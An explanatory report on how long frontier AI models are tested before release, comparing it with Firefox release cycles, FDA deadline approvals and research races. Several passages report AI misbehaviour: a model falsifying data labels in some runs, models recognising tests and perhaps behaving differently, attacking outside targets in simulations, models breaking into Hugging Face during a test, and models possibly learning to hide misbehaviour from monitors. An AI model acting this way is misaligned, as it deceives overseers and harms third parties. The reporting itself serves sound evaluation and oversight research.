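Readers also need to know whether an evaluator was free to publish a bad result. METR worked on both OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve each post. A company with that power can ask for changes or delay a finding by withholding approval.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the report to check for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions about safety. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

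METR supports some review because developers will share more technical detail if they can keep it confidential. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. Outside evaluators who refused all restrictions might have had only the public version to test.

Readers can't see a blocked report. If a developer commissions ten evaluations and blocks the three alarming ones, the public sees seven reassuring reports, each of which could be accurate. A developer could avoid this problem by limiting its right of review to specific confidential details, setting a deadline for objections, and letting the evaluator disclose that it had removed something.

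## How long are AI models tested before release?

AI developers and outside evaluators have disclosed testing times ranging from three days to about two and a half months, most of them three weeks or less. These times are hard to compare because some are the number of days an evaluator had access to the model, and others are the number of days the evaluator spent testing it. Developers seldom disclose how long their own staff tested a model.

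### What does a testing time measure?

External evaluators often have access to a model before its public release for longer than their evaluation takes. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025. The evaluation took three weeks, and METR shared preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

Neither figure measures how much work the evaluator did. Two people testing a model for three weeks do 30 person-days of work, which a team of 70 could do in half a day. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, but it was also OpenAI's largest investor, so it was not an independent evaluator.

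When a developer releases a model in stages, it is unclear when pre-release testing ends. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing before the wider release. Astra also went to a limited set of organizations first, but paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A developer will report a longer testing time if it counts up to the wider release instead of the first one.

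Available dates show roughly how long OpenAI had to test two of its models before release, but not how many days it spent testing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so it could have tested the finished model for up to that long. It began evaluating Astra a few days before announcing that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and released it 27 days after the announcement.

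For automated tests such as searches for jailbreaks, computing power is a better measure of effort than calendar days, because the same search finishes sooner on more chips. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of its automated jailbreak search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would take more than eight days on 1,000 chips or 20 hours on 10,000. The figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking models, so the total was higher.

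### The disclosed times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing durations that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026, with quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table uses those figures and adds two later models. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

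| Released | Model | Evaluator | Access window | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Outside experts | About 2.5 months (inferred) | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | About 1 week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | – |
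| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Under 1 week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | – | 2 weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | – | 8 days |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | At least 2–3 days |
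| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | – | 3 working days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | – | 8 days |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | – | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | – | 3 days |

The GPT-4o figure of two and a half months is the least certain. It runs from early March 2024, when OpenAI's outside experts began red-teaming the model (attacking it to find its weaknesses), to the model's release on May 13. The red-teaming continued until late June, and any one expert may have had much less time before the release.

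OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says METR's work took 15 days, while METR's own report says it took three weeks. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview together, but METR had o1-mini for 12 days before finishing its evaluations and o1-preview for only six.

Evaluators often test a checkpoint that differs from the released model. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio divided its eight days on GPT-5.5 between two pre-release versions.

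The row for GPT-5.6 Sol is empty, although several organizations tested the model. METR describes its access in detail but gives no dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card summarizes evaluations by METR, the UK institute and Apollo without stating how long any of them took. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions several checkpoints but not how long the testing took.

### What testers told reporters

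Citing eight people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Testers had only days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

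Some complaints were about the depth of testing. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to find out, for example, how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. This requires custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticized the company for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it released.

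OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR worked on o3 for at least 15 days, so at least one outside evaluator had more than a few days. The six-month figure for GPT-4 covers the whole testing period, while the figure for o3 is the time individual testers were given. A fair comparison would need the time individual testers had with GPT-4, which nobody has published. People who worked on several models can still compare their own experience of each.

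Testers made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some had far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap limited how many tests they could run.

A daily cap on test attempts can matter as much as the number of days allowed for testing. If an evaluator needs 3,000 attempts without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the connection allows 500 attempts a day, the test takes six days. If two evaluators share the connection equally, it takes 12. In a three-day window, each of them could make only 750 attempts, which would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 250.

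Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This gives evaluators a reason not to complain publicly about a short testing period. Anonymous accounts avoid that problem, but readers can't check which model or evaluator they describe, or how much time the tester had previously.

### A survey that found longer windows

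In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access any external evaluator had to a model before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4.

These answers give the longest time any one evaluator had, so a company that gave one evaluator six weeks and nine others three days each would report more than five weeks. Google DeepMind and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so outsiders can't ask the evaluators to confirm the times. Both companies also limited how much evaluators could use the models, although the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers.

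OpenAI's answer is shorter than the four weeks METR reported for the same model. Both figures could be correct if METR's access was interrupted or ended before the release, since the survey question was about continuous access.

The survey suggests that the table may exaggerate how common short testing windows are, because most of the table's rows are about OpenAI and Anthropic. But the institute's survey also has large gaps. It includes no duration for Anthropic or for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and nothing on external testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

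### Do the figures show a decline?

Much of the drop in the table, from about two and a half months for GPT-4o to three days for Astra, could come from a change in what the figures cover. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole program with many testers, while the Astra figure covers one evaluator, Apollo. OpenAI also had Astra tested by the UK institute, SecureBio, the security company Irregular and four private red-teaming organizations, but the system card doesn't give durations for those tests.

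Comparing the same evaluator's testing times over time is more reliable. METR's testing time grew for about a year, from six days on o1-preview in 2024 to about a week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at least 15 days on o3 and three weeks on GPT-5. It then fell to two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the length of testing.

The UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days to test Opus 4.5 and three working days to test Opus 4.6. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a week for each of the two Opus models. The UK institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but three models are too few to tell whether this is a trend or the result of one launch's circumstances.

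Missing figures could bias the table in either direction. Developers may be less willing to publish a testing window if it is embarrassingly short, which would make the windows in the table longer than is typical. But evaluators may mention their time mainly when they think it was too short, as METR did when it wrote that its work on o3 took "only three weeks", and that would bias the table toward short windows.

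Developers also release models more often, and many new versions differ little from the last. An evaluator that has its tests and tools ready needs less time for a small update. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within about four months. The UK institute tested all three, for up to 18 days in total, and could reuse what it had learned from one model on the next. A shorter testing period for each model doesn't necessarily mean less testing over a year.

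The explanation that evaluators needed less time only for minor updates doesn't fit Astra. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, yet Apollo had only three days with it.

Automation is a better defence of short testing windows. In its three days, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. Apollo ran another 20,000 with prompts that included a warning about the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified labels in none of them. By the rule of three, this result supports a falsification rate below about 1 in 6,700 for that task with that warning. A team reading every result by hand could not have collected this much evidence in three days.

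Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had limited time and Astra often showed awareness that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned this possibility in about half of the samples. Computers can repeat a task thousands of times overnight, but researchers still need time to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

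The figures therefore don't establish a general decline. Based on testers' accounts, some evaluators probably have less time than they used to, but it is unclear how many, or how much less. The evidence is much stronger that outside evaluators sometimes have only days with a leading model. For Astra, both Apollo and the UK institute reported that limited time had weakened their results.

To settle the question, developers would have to publish the same facts for every release: when each evaluator got access, when it received the final version, how many days and people it used, what caps applied, and when the developer ran its own tests. Readers could follow the trend only from now on unless developers also published these facts for older models such as GPT-4.

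### What a short window prevents

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and try known attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build special tools for it or repeat failed tests. By this standard, nearly every evaluator in the table had too little time, and most also had less than the 20 business days that a European code of practice suggests. The argument draws on published evaluations and discussions with experts, since nobody has given the same evaluators different amounts of time and compared what they found.

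New tests matter most when a model does something that older tests don't cover. Apollo lacked the time to develop new tests for Claude Opus 4.6, so it gave no formal assessment. For Astra, the UK institute built a new test based on recent cases of models attacking real software projects, but it couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would detect misbehaviour when Astra worked as an agent.

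Cost can be an obstacle to a new test even when there is enough time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

A short testing period also makes it harder to find the limit of a model's abilities. When OpenAI tested Astra against a browser, the model's attack first succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The testers then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

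An evaluator could fit one such attempt into a three-day window, or run several at once if its access allowed, but would have little time to study why they failed, improve the tools and try again. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect short evaluations to miss some dangerous abilities. They also think short evaluations can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers can't recheck a false alarm.

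The UK institute's new test of Astra shows why a surprising result needs follow-up. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. The institute was still running experiments to check this when OpenAI released the model.

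Evaluators also need time to check fixes. After OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against cybersecurity jailbreaks, the UK institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. Lack of time may not have been the reason, but evaluators have little time to retest if the testing period ends soon after their first results.

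Mistakes in the tests can take longer to find than the testing period allows. On September 22, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. Its staff had also found, while reading through earlier results, that some checkpoints could work out part of the answer to a biology test from a label in the test's software. Evaluators who see only the final scores would miss this kind of error.

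Some testing starts only after release. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of biology before release, but tested its biological safeguards after the limited release had begun. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with more than 90% for the best models on the same test. OpenAI had started with a small group of partners, so fewer people had access during this testing than if it had released the model to everyone at once.

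Charnock and colleagues note that a longer testing window requires the developer's staff to supervise the evaluation for longer and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during a long window, so the evaluators' first results may describe a version that nobody will use. A developer can reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early checkpoint to prepare their tests on, then enough time with the final version to repeat the important ones.

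Evaluators can't answer every question before public release, even with a long testing period. METR worries that training may teach models to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring rather than stop misbehaving, and thinks evaluators could check for this only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A model can also do harm before its public release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued afterward that a misaligned model would already cause harm in training or internal tests. Other evaluators told Axios that outside testing should begin during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests of GPT-5 had finished only after the company had deployed the model broadly internally.

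## What do shorter release cycles do to testing?

Outside evaluators of AI models have published too little about their work to show what they lose when they have less time. Many software projects keep much better records, including every test, bug report and crash, so researchers can compare the same project before and after its release schedule changed.

Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year. From Firefox 5 onward, it released one every six weeks, partly to keep up with Google's Chrome.

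### Firefox before and after 2011

Mäntylä and colleagues studied the records of Litmus, the system Mozilla used to organize tests of the whole browser. About 90% of these tests were manual. In one, a person visited two sites, clicked Back and Forward, and checked that the right pages appeared. The records cover June 2006 to June 2012, when 6,058 people ran 1,547 test cases a total of 312,502 times. Five of the major versions came out under the old schedule and nine under the new one.

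The researchers also counted every alpha, beta and minor update as a release. By this definition, the median gap between releases fell from 26 days to seven. A longer gap allows more tests, so they divided each count by the length of the gap in days. The table shows the median of these daily figures. The last two columns show those medians multiplied by the median gap, as a rough estimate of the testing behind each release.

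| Measure | Old schedule, per day | New schedule, per day | Old schedule, per release | New schedule, per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test executions | 51 | 127 | 1,320 | 890 |
| Different test cases | 10.7 | 14.0 | 277 | 98 |
| Testers | 1.7 | 1.0 | 43 | 7 |
| Builds (compiled versions) tested | 0.43 | 0.25 | 11 | 2 |
| Operating systems | 0.27 | 1.29 | 7 | 9 |

Test executions per day rose two and a half times, but each release got about a third fewer of them. A fixed set of checks would produce this pattern. A team that runs the same 900 checks before every release runs 35 a day when releases are 26 days apart and 129 a day when they are seven days apart. When Mäntylä and colleagues controlled for the time between releases and the release date, the rise in daily executions disappeared. With the same controls, the number of different test cases per day, which had seemed roughly unchanged,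 was significantly lower under the new schedule.

The scope of testing narrowed sharply. Testers ran almost 1,100 different test cases on the Firefox 4 series, 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. A Mozilla quality assurance engineer told the researchers that the team had to "cut the fat" by concentrating on areas prone to failure and worrying less about support for older systems. The engineer considered the narrower scope the new schedule's greatest strength because it let the team examine a few areas deeply.

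The tests also became more repetitive. The median similarity between the test cases chosen for one release and the next rose from 0.77 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 means no more similar than chance and 1 means identical. Repeating tests is a good way to check that old features still work, but not to find new faults.

Mozilla lost most of its volunteer testers after it shortened its release cycle. In all, 6,010 people tested versions on the old schedule and 105 tested versions on the new one. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate, but the engineer said that a small group couldn't represent the variety of Firefox's users. Mozilla therefore often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

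Testing also moved closer to the release date. Under the old schedule, the average test took place with 36% of the time between releases left, or about nine days before a typical release. Under the new schedule, it took place with 20% left, or about a day and a half, which leaves little time to fix any problems. The engineer did not confirm this change and thought deadlines had always driven testing.

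### What one project cannot show

Some tests that appear to have been lost may have moved elsewhere. Testers tried far fewer language versions of Firefox by hand after 2011, but the engineer said Mozilla had automated those tests and now covered more languages than before. Litmus held few automated tests and no record of the staff's everyday use of unfinished versions.

Mozilla also changed its schedule only once, so the comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed around 2011, such as other Mozilla projects competing for testers. Controlling for the date removes a steady trend, but not a sudden change that coincided with the new schedule. A stronger study would compare Firefox with a similar browser that kept releasing once a year.

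Nor do these records show whether the narrower tests let more faults through. For that, researchers need data on what happened to users.

### Did Firefox get worse for its users?

Two studies of the same transition examined crashes and bug reports from 2010 and 2011. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared 25 major and minor versions from the old schedule with 11 from the new one. They counted only bugs connected to crashes, and divided the number reported after each release by the number of days until the next release.

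The study found no significant difference between Firefox versions on the old and new release schedules in the number of bugs reported per day after release, or in the number of crashes per day. When Firefox did crash, the median time from starting the browser to the crash was shorter on the new schedule, at six minutes compared with about 11 on the old one. These medians exclude sessions that ended without a crash, so they don't mean that the browser crashed more often.

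Developers fixed bugs faster on the new schedule, in a median of six days instead of 16, but they fixed a smaller share of them. They fixed at least half of the post-release bugs in nearly every version on the old schedule, but in no version on the new one.

For *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues asked six Mozilla employees to explain these results, and two replied. One said that some bugs are trivial while others take weeks of careful work, and that developers now postponed the harder ones to later releases. That would shorten the typical fix time even if developers worked no faster.

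The study's dates may exaggerate both differences. Firefox 5 was only six months old when the crash data ended, so a bug that needed a year to fix might not yet have counted as fixed. The slowest fix took 654 days under the old schedule and 159 under the new one.

One of the two employees thought the earlier crashes probably came from large changes in Firefox 4 that happened to coincide with the new schedule. The other suspected problems with merging the roughly 30 branches of code that developers now maintained in parallel.

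Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that quality stayed the same. Suppose the payroll company makes 80 changes a year, and each has a 5% chance of adding a serious fault that the tests miss. Customers would encounter about four such faults a year, whether the company releases all the changes at once or ten at a time. If narrower testing raised the chance to 6%, the total would rise to about five. A study of only 36 versions with widely varying bug counts could easily miss an increase of that size.

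### Comparing many projects

*Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, by Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021), covers 420 open-source projects that typically put out a release every few weeks or more often. The researchers identified 327,579 bug reports and sorted the gaps between releases into five groups, the shortest lasting two to five days and the longest more than a year. They then looked for sequences of gaps associated with better or worse bug handling.

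They found no statistically significant difference in how quickly developers fixed bugs, what share they fixed, how quickly someone took responsibility for a bug, or how many bugs remained from one release to the next. Other ways of grouping the gaps gave the same result for bug fixing.

This study covers more projects than a study of one browser, but all of them already released often, and half of the gaps between releases were ten days or shorter. The result suggests that a project can go from monthly to weekly releases without handling its bugs noticeably worse. It is weak evidence about moving from yearly releases to one every six weeks, as Mozilla did. The study also didn't measure how much anyone tested or how often the products failed in use.

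Good measurements are rare. Mäntylä and colleagues also reviewed about 50 papers on rapid releases and found that many relied on opinions from interviews and surveys. Khomh and colleagues mention that Escrow.com cut its defects by 70% after moving to two-week cycles. But the company reorganized its teams and adopted several other practices at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the shorter cycles.

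### Less testing, or smaller releases?

The Firefox findings are easier to reconcile if testing per change matters more than testing per release. A six-week release contains far fewer changes than a yearly one, so it needs fewer tests to give each change the same attention. Mozilla's average number of active developers also rose from 145 a month to 227, and the typical share of code changes that fixed bugs rose from 76% to 88%. Some of that growth had begun before the new schedule, but it could have offset the narrower testing.

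Running fewer tests is riskier when a change to one part of a program can break another. For example, a programmer who adjusts the overtime rules in a payroll program might accidentally alter how it handles February. Testing only the overtime rules at each release will never catch this error, whereas running every test once a year will catch it if the tests include February. Frequent releases are therefore safest when the team can automate its tests of old features and run all of them before each release.

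Mozilla's new schedule also shortened the time between releases much more than it reduced the testing of each feature. A new feature still spent at least 12 weeks in the channels for early users before general release. Firefox's experience is therefore little reassurance to an organization that halves the time for testing the same set of changes.

### Hidden shortcuts

Mozilla's testers decided openly what to leave out, but a developer who is short of time can leave things out without telling anyone. For example, a programmer on the payroll team might mark a test as finished after skipping the February cases. The people at the release meeting would then approve the product based on a test plan that only looked complete.

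In 2001, the management researcher Robert Austin proposed a model of when developers take such shortcuts. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the model and reports the first experiments to test it.

Two developers work for the same manager. Each has an unrealistic deadline with probability p, and neither knows about the other's. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. A developer with an unrealistic one must either admit to a delay or finish on time by cutting quality, which the manager can't detect.

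Admitting to a delay carries a penalty, C, only if the other developer seems to be on time, which makes the late one look bad. A shortcut carries a smaller penalty, Q1, which comes from the harm poor software does to the reputation of everyone in the company. If both developers take shortcuts, each bears a somewhat larger penalty, Q2, which is still less than C.

Suppose one developer has an unrealistic deadline and expects the other to be honest. The other will be on time with probability 1 - p, so the expected cost of admitting to a delay is (1 - p) × C. The cost of a shortcut is Q1. Honesty is at least as good when

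(1 - p) × C ≤ Q1

which means that p must be at least 1 - Q1/C. If C = 4 and Q1 = 2, the threshold is 50%. When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, honesty costs 2.4 and a shortcut costs 2, so the developer takes the shortcut. When 90% are unrealistic, honesty costs only 0.4, because the other developer is probably late too.

The model therefore implies that tighter deadlines increase shortcuts at first, but that once unrealistic deadlines are common enough, being late is no longer embarrassing and the shortcuts stop.

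This result depends on what each developer expects of the other. If the other always takes shortcuts, an honest developer will be the only one who looks late, however common unrealistic deadlines are. So both developers may keep taking shortcuts even above the threshold. Austin assumed they would settle on honesty because both would be better off.

### Testing the model on students

Basten and colleagues ran two experiments with software students at a German university, using costs that put the threshold at 50%. In the first, 48 students chose between high and low quality in 48 rounds without doing any programming, and changed partners halfway through. In the second, 124 students built simple web pages over 11 rounds. In every round, each student earned points minus the model's costs, and the researchers converted the points into money.

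The model predicts that students will take a shortcut at every unrealistic deadline when p is 40%, and never when p is 50% or more.

| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
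| Web pages | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Web pages | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Web pages | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Web pages | 90% | 40% | 36% |

In both experiments, students facing an unrealistic deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common. But they did not stop taking shortcuts at the threshold. In the first experiment, shortcuts became uncommon only when 90% of deadlines were unrealistic, and mostly after the students had changed partners and knew the game.

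The web-page experiment gives little support to Basten and colleagues' conclusion that time pressure helps in striving for quality. As unrealistic deadlines rose from 40% to 90% of tasks, total shortcuts rose from 26% to 36%. Students were less likely to take a shortcut at any one unrealistic deadline, but they faced more than twice as many of these deadlines. Even the drop in shortcuts per unrealistic deadline is uncertain. It was statistically significant when the researchers counted every decision separately, but decisions by the same pair of students are related, and a test that compared pairs found no significant trend.

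Students in the web-page experiment also reported more delays, on 19% of tasks when 40% of deadlines were unrealistic and on 55% when 90% were. A manager who set that many unrealistic deadlines would have to accept that most work would be late. If the release date can't move, admitting to a delay achieves little, so the developer has less reason to be honest.

The experiments did not include generous deadlines, the usual remedy. In the model, developers take shortcuts only when a deadline is unrealistic, so if only 10% of deadlines are, shortcuts can affect at most 10% of tasks, a lower rate than in any of the eight groups. Basten and colleagues note that extra time has drawbacks, since developers may slow down or add features that nobody asked for. A manager worried about hidden shortcuts could instead try to reduce the penalty for admitting to a delay. In the model, reducing this penalty,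 C, from 4 to 2 makes honesty at least as good as a shortcut at any level of time pressure, provided the other developer is honest too.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Regulators who approve medicines work to deadlines, even though their decisions can kill people. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in exchange for quicker reviews. By 2008 it had promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees paid for about half of its reviews.

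In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. They originally reported serious problems in 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others.

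The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, said the agency's own records had also missed many, and published the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a serious problem, compared with 5% of the other 226.

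The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly five to three, but the association remained. Its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 2 to 18 percentage points. These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result considerably.

It is also unclear whether the deadlines caused the problems. Drugs with doubtful evidence may take longer to review, so reviewers may decide on them close to the deadline. These drugs might have caused more harm even with unlimited review time.

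A larger dispute followed in 2012, when Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA's decisions pile up just before deadlines, and again linked time limits to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticized the paper in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study.

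Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of the problem by studying informal deadlines. Regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Patients later suffered significantly more harm from these drugs, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. An application's difficulty is less closely related to the month its review ends than to whether the review takes all the time allowed. Rushing is therefore a more likely explanation for the harm, although companies may also time their applications around the calendar.

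The findings don't imply that regulators are too lenient in general. A summary of this research from the Cato Institute (2021) points out that even if an agency were too cautious about all drugs, relaxing its standards only at the end of a month would make no sense. It suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some drugs approved in busy periods again before they go on sale.

A drug reviewer's deadline is only partly comparable to a software developer's. A drug company has usually finished its main trials before the review begins, so a shorter review reduces scrutiny of the evidence, not the amount of testing. A developer who runs short of time can remove a doubtful feature or patch it later, but a reviewer can't remove a drug's side effect. Unlike the reviewer, the developer also loses sales during a delay.

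The FDA reviewer's position is closer to that of the people at a release meeting, who must judge evidence others collected, by a deadline they may not have chosen. An external evaluator who is about to lose access to an AI model is in a similar position, but usually can't stop a release, whereas the FDA can refuse to approve a drug.

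## Does competition make organizations test less?

Competition can reduce testing by pushing an organization to change its whole release schedule. Mozilla, for example, began releasing Firefox every six weeks partly to keep up with Chrome. Competition can also affect how long an organization works on a single product, because each extra month improves the product but gives a rival another month to finish first.

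### The risk of finishing second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model this trade-off for scientists who want to publish first. Two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither can see the other's progress. Each chooses how many months, m, to spend on it. The quality of the work, Q(m), rises with time, but by less each month. Whoever publishes first gets more credit, but the runner-up gets some.

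Suppose there is a probability g that the rival is working on the problem, and that the rival may have started up to D months earlier or later. If both plan to work for equally long, each extra month reduces a scientist's chance of finishing first by g/(2D). Let w be the winner's credit, v the runner-up's, and S the average credit a scientist can expect. Let r be the monthly cost of waiting for any credit at all. The best time to stop is when

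Q'(m)/Q(m) = r + g(w - v)/(2D × S)

The left side is the percentage by which another month improves the work, and the right side is the percentage lost that month to waiting and the risk of finishing second.

In the example below, each month of work closes about 15% of the remaining gap to perfect quality. The loss from waiting is 1% a month, D is 12 months, and the runner-up gets half the winner's credit unless otherwise noted in the table.

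| Chance of a rival | Months of work | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 94% |
| 50% | 13 | 88% |
| 100% | 10 | 82% |
| 100%, and no credit for the runner-up | 6 | 64% |

The value of the project doesn't appear in the formula because another month improves a valuable project and a minor one by the same percentage, and the risk of finishing second reduces the expected value of each by the same percentage. Value still matters because scientists invest more in getting a valuable project started, so two teams are more likely to end up working on it at once. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most valuable projects most.

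### A test on protein structures

Hill and Stein tested the prediction on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model of the protein to fit the data. The scientist decides when the fit is good enough, much as a software team decides when to stop testing. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, checks every structure against the same measures of quality, so scientists can't inflate their scores.

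Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They measured each one's potential by predicting its citations from facts available before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared high-potential structures (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th). Teams raced to solve about 6% of the low-potential structures from ordinary laboratories, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential structures. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a low-potential structure and about two and a half months less to finish a high-potential one. The high-potential structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

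The timing figure is less certain than the quality figure because the archive records when scientists collected their X-ray data but not when they began growing crystals.

Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to solve, but this reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap also remained, at about 0.5 standard deviations, when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose important proteins. In that comparison, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

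A better check came from publicly funded groups that try to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They publish about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to race. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential structures, and the quality of their work fell much less steeply as potential rose. If their smaller decline in quality reflects the difficulty of the proteins, then competition led other laboratories to finish high-potential structures over four months sooner and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein regard the quality figure as a lower bound, since the public groups may compete a little too.

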